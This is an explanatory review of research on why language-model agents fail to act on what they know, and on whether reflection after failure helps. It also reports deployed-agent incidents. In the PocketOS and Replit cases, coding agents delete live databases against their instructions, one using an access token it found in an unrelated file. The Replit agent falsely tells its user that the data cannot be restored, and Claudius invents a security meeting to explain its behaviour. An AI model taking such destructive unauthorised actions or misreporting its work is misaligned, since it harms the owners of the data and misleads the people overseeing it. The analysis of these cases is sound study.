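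The dirty knife also illustrates a missing sub-goal, an intermediate step that the instructions only imply. On 644 household situations, Jev chose correctly 71.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose by 5.3 points when Li and colleagues gave it every fact a planner would need, by 16.3 points when they gave it the next sub-goal instead, and to 92.9% when they gave it both. Jev could name the right sub-goal in only 66.8% of the situations, so some of its errors show that it did not know what to do next. But in 37% of the cases where it chose the wrong action, it answered every factual question and the sub-goal question correctly.

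The wording of a task can affect whether a model chooses the right action. Yang and colleagues found that Jev always named the right next step when told to clean a butterknife and put it in a drawer, but did so only 33% of the time when told to put a clean butterknife in a drawer. A planner, or a person who writes out the steps, can supply the missing steps, but extra facts about the room will not.

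Li and colleagues asked 12 systems to name the next sub-goal and choose an action in the same situations. Across all 12, the correlation between naming the sub-goal and choosing the right action is about −0.05, but without GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B it is about 0.85. Both of these systems chose well while rarely giving the official sub-goal. GPT-6.1 gave it in only 35.2% of situations yet chose correctly in 95.3%. They may have been following sensible plans that the answer key did not include, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate.

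### What reasoning before the choice changes

Jev's two-step result suggests that a more general cause is too little computation before the choice. If so, a model that can reason in writing before it acts should have a smaller gap. GPT-6.1's results on the situations with explicit rules fit this. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors there. In most of the other 60, it misread the situation and then repeated the misreading in its own summary of the facts.

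A better test is to compare one model's choices before and after it reasons. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. From the model's internal activity, simple classifiers estimated where it took itself to be. A second method used its past moves to infer how much it valued each position. The researchers combined the two in a measure of how well a move fits the model's own beliefs and values:

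belief-action gap = max over a of E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, chosen move)]

Here g(s, a) is the inferred value of the position reached by making move a from position s, and E averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. This is a form of regret computed from the model's estimated beliefs and values instead of the true odds and payoffs. A model that is wrong about its position can therefore score zero, the best possible score, while moving away from the goal.

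Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The classifiers identified the model's position less accurately after reasoning (13.1% of the time, compared with 34.8% before), so the improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's next move only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

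Okcu and colleagues also give three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way. The move it favoured often changed during its reasoning, but only 14 of 682 such changes came with a factual answer becoming right or wrong.

Written reasoning strongly influences a model's choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move in at least 90% of cases if its initial confidence was 95% or lower, and in 62.5% of cases if it was higher. Jev similarly followed its own wrong predictions once they were in the input. Reasoning can therefore make a model's actions match what it writes without leading to a good decision.

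Reasoning can help a lot with tool use, but not reliably. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models which tools a task needed, and separately had them do the task and recorded which tools they used. For example, to give the capital of France and today's weather there, a model needs a weather service but not an encyclopedia. The score for each task is the number of tools in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number in at least one of them. A model that uses both the weather service and the encyclopedia therefore scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools, the score is 1 for using none and 0 otherwise. The table shows average scores out of 100.

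| Model | Knowing, tools needed | Acting, tools needed | Knowing, no tools needed | Acting, no tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 97.7 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | 98.9 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |

On tasks that needed tools, Qwen's gap was about 41 points without reasoning and less than one point with it. If the two versions also differ in their training, reasoning may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap on the same tasks was about 43 points. On tasks that needed no tools, reasoning widened Claude's gap from about 6 points to 30. Claude recognised more often that it didn't need tools, but it also used them more often.

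The high scores for knowing may also be misleading. Without reasoning, Qwen named at least one tool for 92% of the tasks that needed none. A model that almost always asks for tools will seem to know when it needs them if it is tested only on tasks that require them. Qwen's 41-point gap may therefore reflect a habit of saying yes when asked about tools more than a failure to act on knowledge.

### Teaching models to act on their own estimates

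Even a model with a clear probability in hand can choose against it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on choices such as whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. In one version, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Support is the cheaper option on average if the probability of dropping out is at least:

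100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

A model that puts the risk at 20% should therefore offer support, even though it predicts that the student will stay. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The models also changed their probability estimates when given the stakes, although the evidence about the student was the same.

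Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of cases for three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases. Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on worked examples that used each model's own probability in the calculation. After this training, the three models that already reasoned well contradicted their own estimates in fewer than 2% of decisions, as long as the costs were presented in a familiar form.

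The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the same stakes, for example when they were presented as bets and the training had included no bets or trades. On the least familiar kinds of description, three of the trained models did worse than their untrained versions did with step-by-step prompting. The trained models seem to have learned the calculation partly as a response to certain wordings. The measure also tests only whether a model's action is consistent with its own estimate, so a model that wrongly puts the student's risk at 5% and offers no support gets a full score.

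Similar training might help with longer tasks that require an agent to stick to a plan. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, describe agents that work out that an answer is probably in another section of a scientific paper but then repeat the same search. They trained small models to draft a plan before using any tools. After this training, the models answered questions about papers more efficiently. However, the reported scores combine accuracy with the number of steps and do not measure how often the models followed their plans.

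### Practice in people and in agents

People also start out with simple rules that mislead them, so the comparison with models depends on whether each improves with practice. In the board game Othello, beginners like to flip as many pieces as possible, which often leaves them with few good moves later. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had 32 people play a small version of Othello or one of two other strategy games at least 11 times. Ten of the 11 Othello players got better at positions where one move was clearly best, and all nine players of a game about trapping a cat got better at cutting off its escape routes.

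The researchers also ran four types of agent that carry lessons from one game to the next, each for 128 games. Their choices sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared. The agents wrote sensible advice, such as keeping more moves available in Othello, but did not consistently check their next move against it. Some also made more basic errors that strategic advice can't make up for, such as misjudging where a piece would land in Four in a Row. Guo and colleagues identified these failures by reading examples of play, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The agents' notes changed between games, but the agents were not trained on these games in the way that improved Gemma2's choices in the bandit task.

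## Whether diagnosing a failure improves the next decision

Many agents learn by analyzing each attempt and can use that analysis in the next one. This lets researchers test directly whether analysis helps decisions. The game-playing agents wrote sensible notes after each game but did not reliably play better.

The best-known example is Reflexion, a 2023 system. An agent attempts a task and finds out whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do differently. The system stores the lesson and adds it to the instructions for the next attempt. The model's parameters never change, so it can learn only through the text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Reflexion solved 91% of problems on a standard programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

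Retrying gives an agent another chance to succeed by luck, so the fairest comparison is with an agent that retries without notes. The lessons an agent writes down may also be false. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), points out that these systems store lessons based on the agent's own judgment, without a separate check that they are true.

### Correct diagnoses and avoided mistakes

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scored diagnosis separately from later behaviour. The researchers collected 1,821 records of agents failing at six kinds of task, including text adventure games, household chores and online shopping. Two AI systems marked the main mistakes in each record, and a human expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both now old models, whether the agent could have done better, which steps went wrong, and what the mistake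 was. For the last question, they told the models which steps to look at.

Both models detected a failure in about 94% of the records, but every record contained one, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The steps they identified only partly matched the marked ones. Even when the models had the right steps, the average scores an AI judge gave their diagnoses were 0.75 (GPT-4.1) and 0.60 (Qwen) out of 1. Each model got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the records.

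To test later behaviour, Huang and colleagues showed an agent a record containing one type of mistake, sometimes followed by records without it. They then put the agent into an episode at the point just before the same type of mistake had occurred and let it continue. The table gives the results for mistakes made in a single step, such as repeating a command the game has just rejected.

| What the model got right about the earlier mistake | Cases | Mistake avoided | Mistake avoided in all other cases |
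|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a failure | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Noticed it and found the right steps | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Noticed it, found the steps and diagnosed it correctly | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, because the models almost always noticed a failure. The second row includes the 363 cases from the third. In the other 382, the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed the mistake, and the agent avoided the mistake in only about 21% of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that finding the right steps without understanding what went wrong there may mislead the agent.

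Agents avoided repeating a mistake more often when the diagnosis was fully correct. The difference was 11 percentage points, too large to attribute to chance, which counts against a complete dissociation between diagnosis and avoidance. But the link is weak, with a correlation of about 0.07, and agents still repeated the mistake in more than half of the cases that the model had diagnosed correctly. Some mistakes may also be easier both to diagnose and to avoid, so the diagnosis itself may have contributed little to avoiding them.

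GPT-4.1 diagnosed mistakes better than Qwen in both text adventures and household chores, but it was not consistently better at avoiding them. Averaged over six methods of learning from experience, GPT-4.1 avoided mistakes 29% of the time in the adventures, compared with 34% for Qwen, and 22% of the time in the chores, compared with 21%. Two models are too few to establish that skill at diagnosing mistakes is separate from skill at avoiding them, and once GPT-4.1 had made a mistake, it usually repeated it fewer times than Qwen did.

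A diagnosis can fail to help because it is fluent but wrong, because it is correct but too narrow for the next situation, or because it is correct but the agent doesn't use it.

### Fluent but wrong

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old records of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5 in a simulated household. In 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent had written reflections, it mostly repeated itself from one attempt to the next. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the task before every attempt.

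When the researchers reran the tasks without memory, the agent solved two on the first attempt. With its notes, it had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. Without notes, it still failed to solve the remaining 14 within ten attempts, so the false notes were not the only obstacle. In the old records, however, the agent solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, supposedly while it had the false notes. The records may have paired some tasks with another task's notes, which could also explain why no reflection named the right object.

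*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that held a recipe telling it to mix the ingredients. After an early action failed, the agent wrote that it needed the item's correct name. It had already picked up the recipe using a shortened name, which was evidence against this diagnosis. It still kept rewording the diagnosis and tried 39 variants of the names, but never gave the command to mix.

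Models also repeat faults after someone else has found the failure. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without reusing existing ones. Each question needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Three AI judges checked each question, and each model then reflected on its rejected questions and tried to replace them.

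The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But it could not have fallen, since the models kept their valid questions and replaced only the rejected ones. About 27% of the replacements were valid, hardly better than the first attempts. When a replacement failed, it had the same kind of fault as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance. (Chance is so high because a few faults were very common.)

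Asking for replacements without any written reflection worked about as well as two of the three styles of reflection. The third style, in which the model explained its mistake, did better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. The task mattered more. Only 13% of the replacements were valid when the models had to invent questions from nothing, compared with 44% when they could borrow trick questions from outside the test. Even when borrowing was allowed, o4-mini chose a riddle about spreading lily pads that was part of the test, writing that it was widely shared but not part of the test. On the second attempt, the model defended the same riddle and submitted it again.

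### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Sometimes a run fails even though the agent made no mistake, and a model that has to explain the failure may invent a mistake. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 made-up situations similar to the earlier choice between tools A and B. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The logs were long enough that one more result could not change which tool was better.

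Nakayashiki fixed and published a plan before testing 11 current models. Each model wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. With the lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. If the tools' success rates differ by 30 points, the lesson raises average regret from about 0.001 to 0.035 successes per run.

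The models wrote these lessons using an instruction from an existing memory system. After a failure, it tells them to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. That wording implies that something was wrong with the run. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. One added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

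| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, added note | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
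| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The changed instructions helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. Nakayashiki also didn't test them on failures that carry information. An instruction that leads a model to disregard bad luck might also lead it to ignore a broken tool.

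Half of the logs stated that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points with those logs and 18.1 with the others. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error, because with the other logs, a recent failure might mean the tool still has a fault. But the lesson gave the model no evidence beyond the log and the last result.

Some of the lessons were sensible advice for a different situation. In one, Qwen wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this to its first choice in a new run and picked the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

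It is unclear how much of the harm came from the advice itself, because the lesson also reminded the model of the failure, and Nakayashiki did not include a note that only restated the failure. When the last run had succeeded, models given the same lessons chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, they chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The models therefore showed outcome bias only after failures. The results also show that a model's analysis can make its next decision worse.

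### Right but too narrow

Huang and colleagues show two reflections on the same detective game. One gives specific directions, such as going north from the chief's office and staying out of the restaurant, where the player dies. The other advises the player to examine objects, read any documents and avoid exits that have led to death. The first reflection may be accurate, but it wouldn't help in another game.

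Such lessons can also make an agent perform worse. When the earlier mistake came from a different text adventure, and the agent went straight from that record to the test, agents using any of the six learning methods made less progress (17.6% to 23.0%) than an agent with no memory (23.9%). Agents using a method called AutoSkill scored lowest, even though they avoided the target mistake most often, 46.2% of the time against 26.7% without memory. An agent can therefore avoid a known mistake and still decide badly, because it can make many other mistakes.

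Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents forget early lessons as other records accumulate. One method's avoidance rate fell from 48% to 17% when nine unrelated records followed the useful one. But the rate for the agent with no memory also fell in the same comparison, from 23% to 8%. The later test episodes were probably harder, so forgetting explains only part of the drop.

A narrow lesson may still help if the agent sees it at the right moment. *Sentry* (2026) found that showing an agent lessons throughout a task hurt more when the failure they described was absent than it helped when that failure occurred. Showing the same lessons only after the failure appeared worked better.

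### Right but unused

Dixit and colleagues repeated their 16 household tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Its reflections always named the right object, which is a minimal requirement for a diagnosis, yet it solved only two of the tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 solved with no notes.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler kind of reflection, in which a model looks at its own answer and decides whether to change it. The model guessed a reviewer's rating from 1 to 10 after reading their film review, matched an answer to a mathematics question with the reasoning behind it, and answered questions about the order of events. Crowdworkers did the same three tasks with the same instructions. The table shows scores before and after revision. The rating error is the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better.

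| | Rating error | Mathematics, correct | Order of events, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
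| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at the ratings and changed little on the others. Two newer models also lost points in mathematics, GPT-5-mini by 0.4 and GPT-5.2 by 1.1. People had more room to improve on ratings and the order of events, where they started well behind most of the models, but they also gained five points in mathematics, where they started level with Claude.

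The models could detect some of their errors. In mathematics, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but the new answers were not reliably better. Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers, Claude 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Llama and Mistral 17% each. A random guess among the three remaining options would have been right 33% of the time, so Llama and Mistral would have done better by guessing.

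Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own answer, because that adds no outside information. But the people received no outside information either, and they improved. A second look can help if the first was hasty or incomplete, so the lack of outside information cannot fully explain why the models' ratings got worse. The instructions may also have contributed, because asking a model to agree or disagree with its earlier answer encourages changes. When the researchers asked for a revision only if the model found a specific error, the ratings still got worse, but by less.

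### When reflection beats another attempt

More specific instructions can help a model correct its answer when it rechecks it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the checks that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, make after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five changes concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to fix and asked for the cause of the error, what might have happened otherwise, and a change of strategy. This corrected 43. The test included only wrong answers, so it did not measure how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong.

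Feedback that identifies the fault helps too. *DecompGym* (2026) tested recent models on designing algorithms that split large optimisation problems into smaller ones. The first attempt failed in 119 cases. A second attempt solved 94 of these when the model could reflect on the failure, and 67 when it started again from the original task. The reflecting models could read a judge's reasons for rejecting their work, so the 27 extra successes are due to that feedback as well as to the models' own diagnosis. Without that feedback, models kept making the same error. An audit rejected 64 of the fresh attempts made over up to nine retries, 63 of them for claiming without proof that a solution was the best possible.

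*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a reflection method, Reflexion, with plain retries, with no judge to explain failures in either case. Three small or fast models each had up to six attempts at simple web tasks and online purchases. Reflexion raised the success rate in four of the six combinations of model and task and lowered it in two.

| Model | Web tasks: plain retry | Web tasks: Reflexion | Purchases: plain retry | Purchases: Reflexion |
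|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

In one purchase, the reflecting agent stuck to its explanation of the first failure and never succeeded, while the agent without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. A lesson can therefore reduce the variety that makes retrying useful. Bai and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 134 household tasks. Within six attempts, the agent solved 74.6% of the tasks when it never saw its reflections, 76.1% when it always saw them, and 81.3% when the researchers hid them at random a quarter of the time.

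In a further test, a model proposed several courses of action after each failure and decided how many of the remaining attempts to give each one. This beat plain retries in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on web tasks and 8 to 17 points on purchases. The gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX, however, could be due to chance.

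## What deployed agents say after their own failures

Companies now let agents run real shops, databases and software projects, and when something goes wrong, people often ask the agent to explain itself. Three such cases have enough detail to compare the agent's actions with its explanation. These cases are messier than the controlled tests of learning from failure, but the agents' decisions had real consequences.

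### The shop that kept giving discounts

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the trial, says that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It was told to make a profit but lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into many discounts.

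One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

A failure of memory may explain this apparent knowing-doing gap. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius relied on notes, and it may not have had its new policy in view when the next customer asked for a discount. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius may have agreed with the employee who criticised the discounts and then with the customers who wanted them, without ever settling on a view about pricing.

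Claudius also explained its own behaviour falsely while running the shop. On 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting in which the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended. So an agent's behaviour can improve after it explains a mistake, even if it invented the explanation.

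Anthropic's December follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in a second phase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had given Claudius customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and it counts this check among the most effective changes.

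Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO", a second agent that set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

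Too many things changed between the two phases to tell how much each one contributed. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Still, the change Anthropic singles out made the agent check relevant facts before it chose, rather than reflect more afterwards.

### The agent that listed the rules it had broken

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting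 a storage volume, and used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them, and said nobody had asked it to delete anything. It wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

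Much of this is good post-hoc analysis. The agent could have followed all of that advice at the time, because it already had the rules and could have looked up the volume or asked Crane. The choice was also bad by the standard of regret. Suppose that asking would have delayed the work by ten minutes, and that losing the database would cost the company 30 hours. Deleting without asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of hitting the live database is below:

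10 minutes / 1,800 minutes = 0.6%

An agent that was guessing had no grounds for being that sure.

The account explains the causes less well, because the agent blamed only itself. Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and it kept the volume's backups in the same volume. The agent's statement, as Crane quotes it, mentions none of this, not even the token. Someone who relied on the statement might leave the token where it was and tell the next agent to be more careful.

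The agent also wrongly called the deletion irreversible. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. The agent's mistake is understandable, since users could not undo a deletion made this way at the time. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay during which they can.

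Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks why anyone would expect a chatbot that had just made a major mistake to assign blame accurately. It adds that such a forceful confession would raise the worry that the human was really at fault.

### The false statement in the Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that it nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

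When Lemkin found out, he asked the agent a question that began, "So you deleted our entire database without permission". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent said yes and listed the instructions it had broken. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of work. Asked to rate the severity out of 100, it answered 95.

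The agent correctly admitted that it had deleted the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion publicly and called it unacceptable. But the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin says the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, did not work for databases, and that the agent had destroyed every version of this database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that explicitly includes database changes.

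Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because the agent was wrong. He probably meant that the data was not permanently lost, since Masad confirmed the deletion.

Lemkin called the agent's false statement about the rollback a lie, but the agent may not have known that the rollback would work. Either way, this was the part of its account that mattered most for what to do next, because Lemkin had to decide whether to try the rollback whether or not the agent was to blame. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. The agent's claim to have destroyed months of work depended on the same error.

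The agent's claim that it "panicked" is different, because nobody can check it against a log. Models learn to write from human text, in which people who break rules under pressure often say they panicked. The agent could have given that explanation whatever caused the deletion.

### Why the record is full of confessions

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unauthorised cyberattack during a test.

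The PocketOS case shows that an agent can make a bad choice and then explain largely correctly what was wrong with it. Such cases can't show how often this happens, because people mainly ask for explanations after failures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad, and it could explain 90% of either kind well. If people ask only about the bad ones, they will get nine good explanations of bad decisions and miss the 891 good explanations it could have given of good decisions. The agent will look like a good explainer that decides badly, even though 99% of its decisions were good. News coverage adds to this bias, because a deleted database makes a better story when the agent gives an eloquent confession than when it returns a dull error message.

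The way people ask also affects the answer. Lemkin's question already accused the agent. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. Models will also apologise for things that never happened. To show how easily ChatGPT produces apologies, the blog AI Weirdness falsely told it that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive.

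If a model tends to admit fault whenever someone accuses it, the admission is weak evidence of fault. Suppose an agent confesses 95% of the time when it is at fault and 90% when it is not. Someone who thought the agent was 50% likely to be at fault should raise that only to 51% after a confession. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the evidence that the agent deleted the data comes from Railway and Masad, and it would be just as strong if the agents had denied deleting anything.

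A better study would pick decisions at random from an agent's logs, both good and bad, and ask the agent about each in the same neutral words. Researchers could then compare each explanation with the decision and count how often one is good and the other bad. To find out why this happens, they would also need to know whether the model's stated reasons produced its choice.

### How well models know their own decision rules

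An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the model's choice. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported an influential early test of faithfulness. In tests of this kind, researchers plant a hidden cue that pushes a model towards a certain answer. If the cue changes the answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. Such cues mislead newer models less often, so this method now reveals less about them.

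Another approach is to ask the model what would have changed its prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have led it to predict low risk, and it answers that a pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can check this counterfactual explanation by starting a fresh session and giving the model the same patient's details with the pressure changed to 110.

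*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In three simplified tasks, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, such as age and education, and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on every input and map exactly where its prediction changed.

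They then graded the model's counterfactuals in two ways. A counterfactual is valid if it really changes the model's prediction. It is minimal if no smaller change would have done so. For valid counterfactuals, the researchers measured how far the model overshot:

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means overshooting by the whole range of the data. If the model's prediction changes at a blood pressure of 110, then 110 is valid and minimal, 80 is valid but not minimal, and 120 is not valid.

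When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but the change was usually far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet), which is correct but reveals almost nothing about how the model judges houses.

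When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and more capable models were not consistently better.

Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the models failed because they compared distances poorly or made unstable predictions. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four inputs every time, and 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. The best clue was that, in 30 samples of its written reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if the question were about some other model. Telling it to predict itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers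 suggest that training teaches models to predict the outside world but gives them little incentive to learn to predict themselves.

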